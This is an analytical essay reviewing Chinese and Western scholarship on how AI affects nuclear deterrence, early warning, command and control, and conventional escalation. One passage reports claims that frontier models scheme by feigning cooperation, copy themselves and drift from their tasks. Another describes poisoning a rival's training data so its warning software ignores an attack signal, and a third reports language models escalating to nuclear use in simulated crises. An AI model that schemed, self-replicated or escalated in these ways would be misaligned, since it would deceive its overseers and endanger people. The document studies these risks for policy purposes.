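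Pimpale (2026) makes the most worrying case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, and it doesn't depend on AI seeing through disguises. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the engineering work behind satellites, missiles and interceptors, and cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth. A country with a big lead in AI could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in space and enough radar satellites to track launchers, while its rival still paid the old prices for every new missile.

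Pimpale's own figures don't fully support a fall in costs to a tenth of their current level. At two American rocket companies, research and development takes 28–48 percent of spending and administration 21–22 percent, so if AI made both free, costs would fall only to between a third and a half. Production, which includes materials, welding and launches, would also have to become much cheaper, as Pimpale expects. The argument also assumes that the American lead would last long enough to build everything, even though China could see the satellites being launched.

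Chinese doubts about tracking may be less widespread than they look from abroad. A 2025 survey of Chinese writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, describes a continuing debate in which "some experts" doubt that drones could hunt launchers and "others" doubt that undersea vehicles could hunt submarines. It cites the 2020 volume of Peking University's *Journal of International Studies* for both groups, and their points match Jia and Wang's article in that volume. The survey cites a wider range of authors for the worried side, including Ding and Jiang.

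### Submarines

In theory, submarines should be China's safest nuclear weapons. Seawater blocks radar, so hunters rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that AI could help hunters by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and radar satellites, and by directing undersea drones to follow up.

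Winter-Levy doubts that this will work well enough. Undersea drones have short endurance and communicate poorly, and the ocean is enormous and getting noisier. Defenders can also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Tom Stefanick, a submarine warfare expert whom Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second strike for at least 20 years. Horowitz adds that even for Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow waters, the number of sensors needed would require advances in batteries and electronics as well as in AI.

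Pimpale disagrees about what satellites can see, arguing that radar can detect a moving submarine's surface wake in some conditions and that lasers could pick out submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Fetter and Sankaran accept that a shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, but operators would already need to know where to point a radar sharp enough to see them. A submarine moving at 5 knots 100 metres down would leave no detectable waves. Captains who want to hide will travel slowly and deep, so the wake method would mostly catch submarines whose captains don't take that precaution.

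China's six Type 094 submarines are far louder than American and Russian boats, according to CSIS. In a crisis they would probably have to stay in protected waters near home, from which even China's newest submarine missile can't reach most of the United States. Winter-Levy recalls that the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines quite successfully between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits. Chinese submarines are vulnerable today for the same reasons, with or without AI. A scholar at Beijing's University of International Relations similarly notes in the Jamestown survey that China has fewer missile submarines than some other nuclear powers and that they perform worse.

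### The arms race

Ding and Jiang argue that in peacetime, China will try to restore its second-strike capability if it thinks American AI threatens it. The countermeasures they list are missiles that are more mobile and better at getting past defences, better concealment, and weapons that could blind or disrupt American surveillance, including electronic warfare and lasers. In their account, Washington's pursuit of superiority forces China to act. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia, also predicts that better tracking will cause arms races.

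The Chinese examples don't show that AI is the cause. Ding and Jiang name the DF-41, an intercontinental missile that can carry several warheads, and the DF-17, which carries a hypersonic glider. Their sources date from 2017 and 2019, before most of the American AI programs they describe, so China was evidently responding to something else, such as missile defence or accurate conventional weapons. The state news agency Xinhua, their source on the DF-17, also calls it a conventional missile in its headline. Ding and Jiang leave out the largest change in China's nuclear forces, the roughly 350 new silos that CSIS expects by the 2030s.

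The DF-17 does point to a good reply to their argument about missile defence. Gliders fly at 40 to 50 kilometres, and the interceptors that protect the whole United States can't hit anything below 100 kilometres. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that such weapons should make retaliation more certain and so reduce the pressure to build more missiles. Jia and Wang similarly expect hypersonic weapons to get through however much AI improves missile defences.

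Ding and Jiang also argue that private firms make it harder to agree on limits. Governments, or bodies that depended on them, developed nuclear weapons, but companies lead in AI and sell it widely. As evidence, they cite contracts such as the US Army's $823 million deal with the data company Palantir. They reason that more participants make bargaining harder, and that firms seeking profit will mass-produce the technology, cut prices and spread it.

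The second half of that is more convincing than the first. Only governments sign arms-control treaties, and private companies built many of the American missiles that Cold War treaties limited. One of Ding and Jiang's footnotes concerns Google, which dropped a Pentagon AI contract after its employees objected, so private firms can also slow military AI. But a company can sell the public the chips and much of the software behind a targeting system, which it can't do with an intercontinental missile.

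Finally, they argue that rivals can't easily tell what AI weapons are for or how many there are. A drone can scout or attack, and better missile warning can support defence or launch on warning. Software can go unnoticed in ordinary data centres, which also makes inspection difficult. This uncertainty can exaggerate the sense of threat that, on their reading of Li, drives governments to arm.

This is sensible, though Ding and Jiang partly confuse an AI system's purpose with the intentions of the state using it. They say people can't read a system's purpose because its inner workings are opaque. But an American planner worrying about a Chinese drone fleet mostly wants to know what Beijing plans to do with it, and even perfectly transparent drone software would reveal little about that.

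In SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn that a nuclear power that fears it is falling behind in AI may spread its forces across more types of weapon or adopt launch on warning. China's silos make launch on warning attractive. CSIS calculates that at most two or three of the missiles in them would survive an American strike in 2035, even if China loaded all the new silo fields, so they would add little to retaliation unless China fired them before the American warheads landed.

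Ding and Jiang suggest that China press all nuclear powers to give up launch on warning. If China did so itself, its second strike would depend mainly on whether its mobile launchers left their garrisons in time.

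## What do they say about AI in nuclear command and control?

A government ready to launch on warning has only minutes to find out whether the warning is true. AI could help it check, but it could also make a false warning look convincing. Ding and Jiang argue both points in one article. They say that AI in American nuclear command could turn a crisis into a nuclear war, but a few pages later they advise Beijing to use the same technology to improve its own warning and command systems and make crises safer.

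### The case for using it

Chinese writers who favour AI in NC3 mostly base their case on information overload. According to the Jamestown Foundation survey, analysts writing in the Chinese *Journal of Intelligence* warned in 2021 that commanders could receive more reports about an enemy's actions than they could absorb. Software could screen the data and separate false warnings from real ones, which would give leaders more time to respond. Some scholars also expect AI to draft responses for a commander to choose from.

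Ding and Jiang make the case for China using AI in NC3 in two sentences. They write that better warning and command systems would lengthen the "decision window" and make analysis more accurate, reducing the risk of misjudgement through haste, bad information or technical faults. Jiang adds in 2026 that AI can make NC3 more resilient as well as faster.

AI can't slow a missile down, so it can give a leader more time to decide only by shortening other steps. Suppose, using invented figures, that a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive. Sensors take 2 minutes to detect it, officers take 8 to confirm the report, and an order takes 5 to reach the launch crews, which leaves the leader 10. If software cuts the confirmation to 3 minutes, the leader has 15. The officers save those five minutes by leaving some of the checking to the software, so the leader depends on the software being right. If they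 repeat its work by hand, the leader gains no time.

Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026) summarises an early paper for Tsinghua's CISS in which Chen and Zhu were also fairly hopeful. They argued that better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information when nuclear rivals distrust each other and can't guess each other's intentions. Zhang Dongdong, of Dalian Maritime University, argued in 2022 that AI would make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement.

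Better information about missiles doesn't always reveal intentions. A satellite may show launchers leaving their garrisons without showing whether their government is preparing to attack or fears being attacked. Chen and Zhu also warned that an arms race could push countries into deploying unsafe AI.

### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

Washington has promised to keep a human "in the loop", which Ding and Jiang take to mean that a person must confirm any decision to launch. They think this person will inevitably come to rely on the machine's judgement.

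One reason they give is that a commander in a nuclear crisis would be under extreme stress, with too much information and only a few minutes to absorb it, while stress wouldn't affect software processing the same data. They cite a team at Carnegie Mellon University that used satellites, existing networks and AI to cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Their source is a 2020 article in an aviation trade magazine, and they don't say that the work involved nuclear weapons.

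The other reason is misplaced trust. Drawing on a 2015 book chapter by Patricia Hardré, they write that people forgive betrayal by a machine more readily than betrayal by another person. Ding and Jiang also point to automation bias and the habit of assuming that a new system has kept the old one's safety checks. Their military example is Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to identify suspected targets in Gaza. Its operators told *+972 Magazine* that they did little more than approve its choices.

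Lavender is good evidence that automation bias affects soldiers, but nuclear command is a rather different setting. Lavender's operators handled many targets, and software mistakes didn't endanger them. A leader deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons would be doing so for the first time and would have to expect nuclear retaliation.

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, goes further, arguing that no leader will ever let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, because politicians have too much confidence in their own judgement and authoritarian ones are even less inclined to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch.

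Ding and Jiang are mainly worried about leaders' dependence on AI for information, rather than about a machine with its own launch authority. Even a leader who would never take a computer's advice may have only the computer's account of what the radars detected. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this doesn't settle the problem. As the Jamestown Foundation survey points out, armed forces can put AI into many parts of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and still leave the decision to people.

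The AI Frontiers commentator agrees with Ding and Jiang about decision time. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response. Hypersonic gliders could evade sensors and cut that to less than 10 minutes, cancelling out any time saved by faster software.

According to Saalman, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University argues that outsiders and users may doubt a nuclear control system's decisions in an emergency because they can't see how AI reaches its conclusions. Such distrust could easily exist alongside too much trust. Officers who have dismissed dozens of false alarms may dismiss a real one, while a leader who has never dealt with an alarm may believe a false one.

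### How the software could go wrong

Ding and Jiang expect the software to fail in four ways, the first because of a lack of training data. A system that has seen very few relevant examples may learn the wrong patterns and misread a tense situation. Software for recognising missiles can learn from sensor records of missile tests and space launches, but software for judging whether an enemy means to attack has no comparable examples, because no nuclear war has ever started between two nuclear powers.

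Software may also misinterpret an attack on a site that serves both nuclear and conventional forces. It can report that a missile has hit a radar station, but it may not interpret the political context well enough to determine whether the attacker was targeting China's nuclear deterrent or its air defences. Human officers would have much the same trouble. AI makes this worse mainly if it gives a confident answer when an officer would admit to not knowing.

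Ding and Jiang think an enemy that faked radar signals, jammed communications or misled sensors might even cause an AI system to launch an unnecessary nuclear attack. It is hard to see why a nuclear rival would want that, since it would probably be the target. It has more reason to hide a real attack than to invent a false one. Terrorists or other third parties might reason differently, and Chinese analysts in the Jamestown Foundation survey worry that they could use AI-aided break-ins to set nuclear powers against each other. The analysts also fear that fake recordings of a country's leaders could be planted where a rival's intelligence service would find them.

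The fourth weakness is bias. Ding and Jiang expect developers in the United States to build the rivalry with China into their software, which would make it more likely to recommend an attack. They give no example, but the false-alarm calculation below suggests how much such an assumption could matter.

Jiang later added data poisoning, the corruption of information that a system learns from or relies on. An enemy has to spoof a sensor at the moment of attack, but can poison training data years earlier. For instance, a country might use an unusual radio pattern in repeated harmless exercises until its rival's software learned to ignore it, then use it in a real attack.

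Analysts at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology also worry about cyberattacks on nuclear systems. According to the Jamestown Foundation survey, they think an AI-aided attack could paralyse these systems before a government worked out who was responsible. This would add to the pressure to use nuclear weapons, especially in a country with a launch-on-warning policy. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weak points, so it isn't obvious which side gains more.

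Jiang also lists several problems with frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems:

- Their reasoning is hard to follow, and their goals may differ from what their makers intended.
- Some scheme, which means that they pretend to cooperate while pursuing another aim.
- Some can copy themselves.
- AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, may gradually drift away from the task they were given.

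Jiang writes that any of these could lead to escalation, but doesn't explain how a scheming model would affect a missile launch. Most of the links in that passage lead to company explainers and news articles about general-purpose AI. A program that only sorts radar tracks is unlikely to have a hidden aim. The warning makes more sense for a model that drafts options for a commander, or an agent with access to military networks.

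Chinese analysts generally seem wary of AI in NC3 but not alarmed by it. In *China and AI-Military Integration*, Yuan (2026), who also co-wrote the 2023 survey with Su, finds that they have fairly little trust in AI and insist on human intervention. Yuan lists their worries as unexplainable errors, rushed decisions, compromised data and autonomous weapons. But Yuan also finds them generally confident that strategic stability will hold, because AI has few nuclear uses so far and nuclear powers hide, harden and duplicate the weapons they would retaliate with.

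### How many alarms would be real?

The argument that AI can separate true warnings from false ones depends on arithmetic that none of these authors does. In an illustration with invented numbers, a warning system makes regular checks, 1 in 10,000 of which coincides with a real attack. The system detects 99 percent of attacks, and when there is no attack, it wrongly reports one in 0.1 percent of checks.

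In a million checks there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms during the other 999,900 checks. So only 99 of roughly 1,100 alarms, or 9 percent, would be real, even though the system gives the right answer on 99.9 percent of its checks.

The share of alarms that are real is (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f), where p is the chance that a check coincides with an attack, d is the share of attacks detected, and f is the chance that a check gives a false alarm when there is no attack. In the table, d is always 99 percent.

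| Chance of an attack at each check | False alarms on quiet checks | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 percent | 9 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 percent | 50 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 percent | 91 percent |

Even 1 in 10,000 is far too high for peacetime. If the system checked once a minute, that rate would mean a nuclear attack about once a week. Nobody has launched a nuclear missile at another country, so every alarm of a nuclear missile attack has been false.

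In a crisis, the chance of an attack may be higher. If it is 1 in 100, an alarm from the same system is real 91 percent of the time. How seriously to take an alarm therefore depends on how likely an attack already was, which is a political judgement that radar can't provide. This also lends some support to Ding and Jiang's point about bias. If developers assume that the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 10,000, their software will give an alarm a 91 percent chance of being real when the correct figure is 9 percent.

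Better software would help. If the odds of an attack at any check were 1 in 10,000, the software could raise a false alarm on only about 1 quiet check in 90,000 for nine in ten alarms to be real. Engineers could test for that error rate on recordings of quiet days, but testing the software against an enemy trying to fool it would be much harder.

A second system with the same error rates would help even more. If the two make their mistakes independently and both report an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises from 9 to 99 percent. But if the same company trained both systems on the same data, the second might repeat half of the first one's false alarms, and the chance would be only 16 percent. Jiang recommends parallel systems, though as a backup in case one breaks down.

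### What the 95 percent counts

Jiang's evidence about AI judgement includes the claim that advanced models tended to choose nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. Jiang links to a King's College London news page, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), about an experiment by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at the university.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

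On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the intention. They chose from 30 steps, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice for that turn. A nuclear action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

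At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 percent. This figure is easy to confuse with the 95 percent in King's College London's headline, which refers to milder nuclear signalling, which covers threats and alerts. Payne found that both sides signalled in 95 percent of games.

Jiang's wording fits the figure for tactical use but makes the models sound more alike than they were. A single strike by either side was enough for a game to count, and games could last up to 40 turns. Claude crossed the tactical threshold in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. The only game without nuclear use was GPT-5.2 against itself, which lasted all 40 turns.

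Full-scale nuclear war happened three times in the simulations. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser strike or threat, and an accident escalated it to full-scale war. The totals include accidents, so some of the tactical strikes may also have been accidental.

The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear fighting used up both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not count in deciding the winner. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable and willing to take risks, and some scenarios warned that the opportunity might not come again. A person trying to win might well have used nuclear weapons too.

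Payne did not compare the models with human players, but cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that did. It found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The study is better evidence for Jiang's worry than the 95 percent figure, though it tested older models.

The AI Frontiers commentator objects that such studies put a machine in a position no government will give it. Payne agrees that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but is concerned with the advice and analysis they may give the people who make them. The objection therefore applies more to the newspaper headlines than to Payne's argument.

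For nuclear command, the effect of deadlines matters more than the 95 percent figure. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in only 17 percent of its open-ended games, but in every game with a deadline. Launch on warning also imposes a deadline, because the decision has to be made before the missiles land. If a model that seemed cautious in tests without a deadline became reckless under time pressure, its users might find out too late.

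Payne cautions that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have caused the change, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Payne also expected newer versions to replace all three models quickly, and they have.

### Does no first use remove the pressure?

Jiang reports that some Chinese experts think a no-first-use policy deals with the combined dangers of AI and nuclear weapons "at their root", because it makes NC3 much less complicated and relieves the time pressure. Jiang adds that the country's second-strike capability must remain reliable for this to work.

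Suppose the invented warning system raises an alarm that has a 9 percent chance of being real. A government that intends to fire before the missiles land has to decide within minutes, and if it fires, there is a 91 percent chance that it is starting a nuclear war by mistake. A government that intends to wait only has to watch for explosions, and if none come, it knows the alarm was false. It doesn't need software that saves five minutes, and an enemy would gain very little by faking an attack.

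But the benefit comes from waiting rather than from the no-first-use pledge itself. A government that had made the pledge could launch on warning and still claim that the enemy had fired first. It would then face the same short deadline and false alarms as a country without the pledge.

China may be moving toward launching on warning. In December 2024 the US Defense Department assessed that Beijing was building sensors in space and on the ground that would give it that option, according to the Jamestown Foundation survey. China's State Council, its cabinet, renewed the no-first-use promise in a white paper of November 2025. The paper also described efforts to build up "strategic early warning" and "rapid response", as Saalman notes.

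Neither source proves that China has decided to launch on warning. The American assessment comes from a rival military and describes an option, and the white paper doesn't mention the practice. Early warning could also help China move mobile launchers out of their garrisons or get leaders to safety. But China's new silos give it a reason to fire early. The Jamestown survey concludes that this shift gives Beijing more reason to use AI to process warning data.

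Ding and Jiang don't fully address this problem. They want nuclear powers to abandon launch on warning, but they also want China to lengthen its decision window, and they don't say what China would have to decide in that time. If China intends to wait, a few more minutes would help it get launchers and leaders out of danger. Those minutes would matter much more if it might fire before confirming an attack.

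Waiting also makes NC3 harder because the country must still be able to send a launch order after nuclear weapons have hit it. Saalman cites an American report which found that a Chinese nuclear order would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, using underground, road-mobile or airborne command posts. Because authority is so concentrated, an attack that killed the leadership or cut its communications might prevent any retaliation.

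Jiang mentions that some experts believe AI makes such an attack possible, so that whoever strikes first wins. Jiang clearly dislikes this way of thinking and asks whether both sides could accept it. That is a good question for governments to discuss, but it doesn't show that the experts are wrong. The best technical rebuttal would be evidence that China's command posts and communications can survive, but China keeps that kind of information secret.

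### What is known about China's own systems

Ding and Jiang discuss AI in American nuclear command in some detail. They quote John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, predicting in 2018 that AI would be important in the next generation of nuclear command. They also discuss an upgrade to the Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which sends orders to the US Air Force. This is a weak example, because the upgrade they describe modernized the system's data storage and memory, which need not involve AI.

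As is usual in this literature, they say nothing comparable about China. They list Chinese progress in drones, electronic warfare, lasers and submarine hunting, citing mostly state media and journal articles, but on warning and command they only recommend improvement.

Public information on AI in China's nuclear forces is "hard to come by", as Yuan writes. Saalman has collected the most material, but had to rely heavily on technical papers, press reports and company websites. The items closest to warning and command vary a good deal in what they establish:

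| Evidence in Saalman | What it supports | What outsiders must still infer |
|---|---|---|
| A company's work from 2015 on using deep learning to recognise targets and combine data from several radars | The state-owned missile maker CASIC was developing suitable methods | Whether China's missile-warning radars use them |
| A PLA contract reported in November 2020 for an AI platform that detects cyber threats | The military was buying AI to protect its networks | Whether those networks carry nuclear orders |
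| A 2022 press report that the Air Force Early Warning Academy had worked on predicting the course of hypersonic gliders with AI | PLA researchers were applying AI to a missile-warning problem | Whether the software works outside the laboratory or is in service |
| AI studies from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs nuclear weapons | Weapons scientists use AI in research | Whether any of it concerns warning or command |
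| The H-6N and H-20 bombers | AI could help their crews combine sensor data and decide faster | Whether either aircraft has it |

Such evidence can mislead. The 2020 contract, for example, describes an "early warning platform" that watches for computer intrusions, but a hurried reader could easily think it watches for missiles. Saalman usually writes that AI "may" be present or "would" improve a system. When other authors repeat these entries without the qualifications, possible uses start to look like actual ones.

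Some evidence points the other way. The AI Frontiers commentator cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the PLA, in which projects using AI for nuclear decisions "did not feature once". This fits the view that Beijing doesn't want machines making such decisions. But the PLA is unlikely to advertise its most secret projects, and a finding about nuclear decisions is little evidence about software that helps a radar operator tell a missile from a satellite launch.

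## Could AI in conventional forces turn a clash into a war?

Leaders are more likely to believe a nuclear alarm during a crisis, so it matters how crises between conventional forces begin and grow. Qi Haotian of Peking University and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua both examined this question in 2021, and both thought software could make a small incident escalate beyond the control of the people in charge.

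### Too capable and not capable enough

Qi argues that AI can upset relations between the Chinese and American militaries through both its strengths and its weaknesses. Qi attributes six dangers to its strengths, two of which concern nuclear weapons. AI may help a stronger country find a weaker one's missiles, and it may let conventional weapons destroy nuclear ones.

The other four could arise in any confrontation. Precise weapons make one decisive blow more tempting than long-term restraint. Cyber defences that reach into a rival's networks look like preparations for an attack. Fast decision aids leave diplomats less time. Software that optimises only for efficiency might recommend killing civilians. Qi gives the example of American special forces in Afghanistan whose missions failed after shepherds spotted them.

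The first of those four comes from game theory. Rivals who expect to deal with each other for a long time have a reason to hold back, because an attack today brings punishment later. Qi gives no figures, so the ones here are invented for illustration. Suppose each period of mutual restraint is worth 3 points to a country, a surprise attack brings 5 points once, and each hostile period afterwards is worth 1. If w is the chance that the relationship continues for another period, the expected total is 3 ÷ (1 − w) for restraint and 5 + w ÷ (1 − w) for attacking. Restraint is at least as good as attacking when w is 0.5 or higher. If better weapons raise the gain from a surprise attack to 9, w must be at least 0.75.

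Qi thinks AI also lowers w itself by shortening the future that rivals expect to share. That is plausible for a strike that disarms the enemy, but much less so for a collision between two drones, since both navies will be back in the same waters the next week.

Three more dangers come from AI's weaknesses. A system trained on limited data may fail when an enemy does something new, and may not be able to tell a bluff from the start of a real offensive. Officers can't see why the system reached a conclusion. The system also has no moral sense of which lessons from past battles it should follow.

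Qi calls it a myth that AI will soon give commanders a full understanding of the battlefield. Qi writes that machines are better at perceiving the present situation, while people are better at grasping where events are heading. Some of this is now outdated. Qi described all existing AI as narrow and suggested that the type of algorithms behind it might be running out of potential. But the language models in Payne's crisis games assessed a rival leader and forecast the next move on every turn, which is the sort of work Qi reserved for people.

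The doubts about reliability have held up better. Fudan's Jiang Tianjiao told *China Daily* in March 2026 that language models still lack the predictability, stability and safety needed for direct use in lethal autonomous weapons (Yang Ran 2026, *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理*).

### Why a false belief can do damage

Qi writes that nuclear powers need only "perceived capabilities" in AI, not real ones, to upset the strategic balance. If a government builds more missiles because it fears a tracking system that doesn't work, its rival still responds to the new missiles. Exaggerated claims can also mislead the side that makes them, because commanders who believe them may take risks that their equipment can't support.

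Qi cites two studies for the point about perception but gives no example of a country that changed its forces because of AI that turned out not to work. Ding and Jiang inadvertently provide a small example, because in 2025 they still counted the Pentagon's secret tracking program as part of the American threat, though it had not been publicly shown to work. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* also warns that changing perceptions of power could cause unintended escalation.

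### Zhu's American evidence

Zhu begins with four general dangers: AI may favour attackers, spread to more countries and terrorists, make the laws of war harder to apply, and carry its technical flaws into military advice. On the laws of war, Zhu cites the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who doubts that a weapon could tell when a civilian picking up a gun does not intend to attack. On the spread of the technology, Zhu counts 155 manufacturers in 33 countries making more than 230 anti-drone systems.

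Zhu then turns to the security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, so that all of them arm and none gains. Zhu thinks the AI race deepens it in four ways:

- AI leaves so little time for decisions that a military accident could escalate against both sides' wishes.
- The United States puts AI into aircraft such as the F-35 and the nuclear-capable B-2 bomber while promising to keep it away from nuclear decisions.
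- Americans wrongly conclude that China wants to overturn the international order.
- Washington cuts technological ties hastily, as when it restricted Chinese-made drones on which its own agencies relied.

Three of the four are complaints about American behaviour. A security dilemma involves fear on both sides, but Zhu says little about how Chinese deployments affect American fears.

Zhu's argument that speed is dangerous relies on an opinion article and a war game. In the article, John Allen and Darrell West of Brookings predicted that "hyperwar", fighting at nearly machine speed, could make a standoff in the South China Sea unmanageable. RAND ran the war game, which it describes as exploratory, for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the game, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended.

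Zhu leaves out another result, which is that the players chose different levels of autonomy for their systems to show how determined they were. Some of the danger therefore came from people deliberately giving up control to impress an opponent, and faster computers alone would not have created it.

Zhu recommends that both countries show restraint, quickly agree on what is off limits, and add military AI to their official talks. Zhu also recommends that scholars write a joint glossary of AI terms, as the two countries did for nuclear security.

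### How the argument had moved by 2026

In 2021 Zhu was unsure whether official talks on military AI would ever happen. In May 2026 the two presidents agreed to hold government talks on AI, and the Chinese discussion has become more practical. That July, CISS published an hour-long conversation between Lu Chuanying of Tongji University and Yasmin Afina of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), hosted by Xiao Qian. In its published outline, about 13 minutes cover how AI affects strategic stability and about 36 cover UN consultations, companies, the China–US talks and building trust.

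The introduction also contains a more open question than Zhu's: whether AI will strengthen stability or increase the risk of miscalculation as decision cycles shorten and military operations become more transparent. Earlier that month, CISS (2026) held a seminar on military AI with researchers from UNIDIR and the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. One of the questions for the closing discussion was which measures governments could introduce within three years.

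Qi's approach has also changed. The 2021 article sorts the dangers by whether AI is too strong or too weak, while the 2026 essay sorts them by the level at which AI is used. Faster drones and better targeting affect a limited area, though their effects may spill over. The danger grows at the level of a whole theatre of war, where AI combines intelligence from many sources and helps to allocate firepower. An isolated incident could then rapidly become a confrontation that neither side can contain. The newer approach is better because it helps a government decide where to look first.

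### Five ways an incident could grow

Speed matters most where firing first brings a large advantage. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, explains that in the missile age, a smaller navy that surprises a larger one with its first salvo may become the larger navy within minutes. Captains already have a reason to shoot early, and software that assembles a target list in seconds makes it easier for them to do so.

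Governments can misread each other's signals without AI. In the autumn of 2020, according to Crisis Group, Beijing took a series of American moves as a possible plan to attack its outposts in the South China Sea. American officials calmed things down by telling the Chinese military that no attack was coming. AI could make such mistakes more common. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to back down. Xiao adds that as systems become more opaque and autonomous, it gets harder for governments to tell a malfunction from an attack.

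Governments send unmanned craft more often because they risk less by doing so. About 100 countries now have military drones, and leaders use them where they wouldn't risk a pilot, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg argues in MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. Having more craft in disputed waters makes accidents more likely.

**Unclear responsibility** slows the search for an explanation. After an accident, investigators may have to work out whether the software, the operator or the commander was at fault. Chinese and European experts discussed this problem in a series of unofficial talks, according to CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law doesn't help much because the status of unmanned warships is unsettled, as the Lowy Institute's *South China Sea's next legal frontier* explains. In *Caught in the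 Undertow*, a study for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Baker (2025) warns that states can exploit such gaps to harass a rival with few legal consequences and may then misjudge the rival's response. But unclear responsibility can also help a government that wants to calm things down, by letting it blame a malfunction without admitting that anyone gave a bad order.

**Overconfidence** takes two forms. Zhu, citing the British scholar James Johnson, worries that leaders who believe AI can always threaten the enemy's nuclear forces will flaunt their strength. Qi worries about officers during an operation. Even with a person in the decision loop, Qi wrote in 2021, the machine determines what that person sees and believes. According to the 2026 essay, a fast battlefield could "seduce" commanders into escalating.

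### A collision in the South China Sea

Suppose a Chinese and an American unmanned vessel meet at night near a reef that China claims. Their collision-avoidance software was trained on the behaviour of crewed ships. Both turn the same way and hit each other. The American vessel loses its satellite link, and its last images show the Chinese bow swinging toward it.

Three minutes later, software on an American destroyer labels the event "probable ramming". A standing instruction on the Chinese side sends two armed drones to check on any vessel that stops reporting. The destroyer's computer shows the drones approaching and recommends switching on the radar that guides its missiles. Ten minutes into the incident, a Chinese shore battery detects the radar, and its software reports that the destroyer is preparing to fire.

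| Mechanism | Where it acts | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | Both navies send vessels closer to the reef than they would send a crew | Fleet commanders, by setting a minimum distance |
| Overconfidence | The destroyer's officers accept "probable ramming" | The watch officer, by asking whether an accident would produce the same images |
| Speed | The drones launch and the radar comes on within minutes | Whoever writes the standing instructions, by requiring an officer's approval for any armed response |
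| Misread signals | Each side takes the other's precaution for preparation to attack | The captain and the battery commander, by radio, or their headquarters through a crisis channel |
| Unclear responsibility | Neither side can show why the vessels turned | Political leaders, by calling it an accident until engineers have read both vessels' records |

The first and third of these interventions happen before the vessels leave port, when there is no time pressure. The watch officer has perhaps a minute to intervene. The two commanders have a little longer, but they have to reach each other, and each has to believe that the other isn't stalling.

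CNAS points out that Beijing would probably think the collision happened in Chinese waters, while Washington would see a challenge to freedom of navigation. Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua, writes in the 2026 CISS collection that someone can now fake a convincing video in minutes, but experts may need days or weeks to expose it. If a fake showed a drowned Chinese sailor, Beijing would face public anger over a death that never happened.

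### Is losing a machine easier to forgive?

Nobody has died in the example so far, and Lin-Greenberg thinks this makes a great difference. In *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022), national security professionals played through crises in which an enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. The results supported the idea that drones help limit escalation. Real incidents point the same way. In June 2019, when relations were already very tense, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone. The World's *Ladder theory* (2022) credits the lack of a crew with keeping the two countries out of a broader war.

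There is also a precedent in the South China Sea, where a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone in 2016. After the seizure, analysts interviewed in Huang's *China and US 'need rules' for underwater drone clashes* called for talks on how to handle such clashes. China returned the drone within a week.

Russia's incursions into NATO airspace in 2025 show both parts of Lin-Greenberg's argument. NATO countries typically tried to shoot down Russian drones, but when three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO aircraft intercepted them without trying to shoot them down. NATO used more force against the drones, but shooting them down didn't lead to a wider war.

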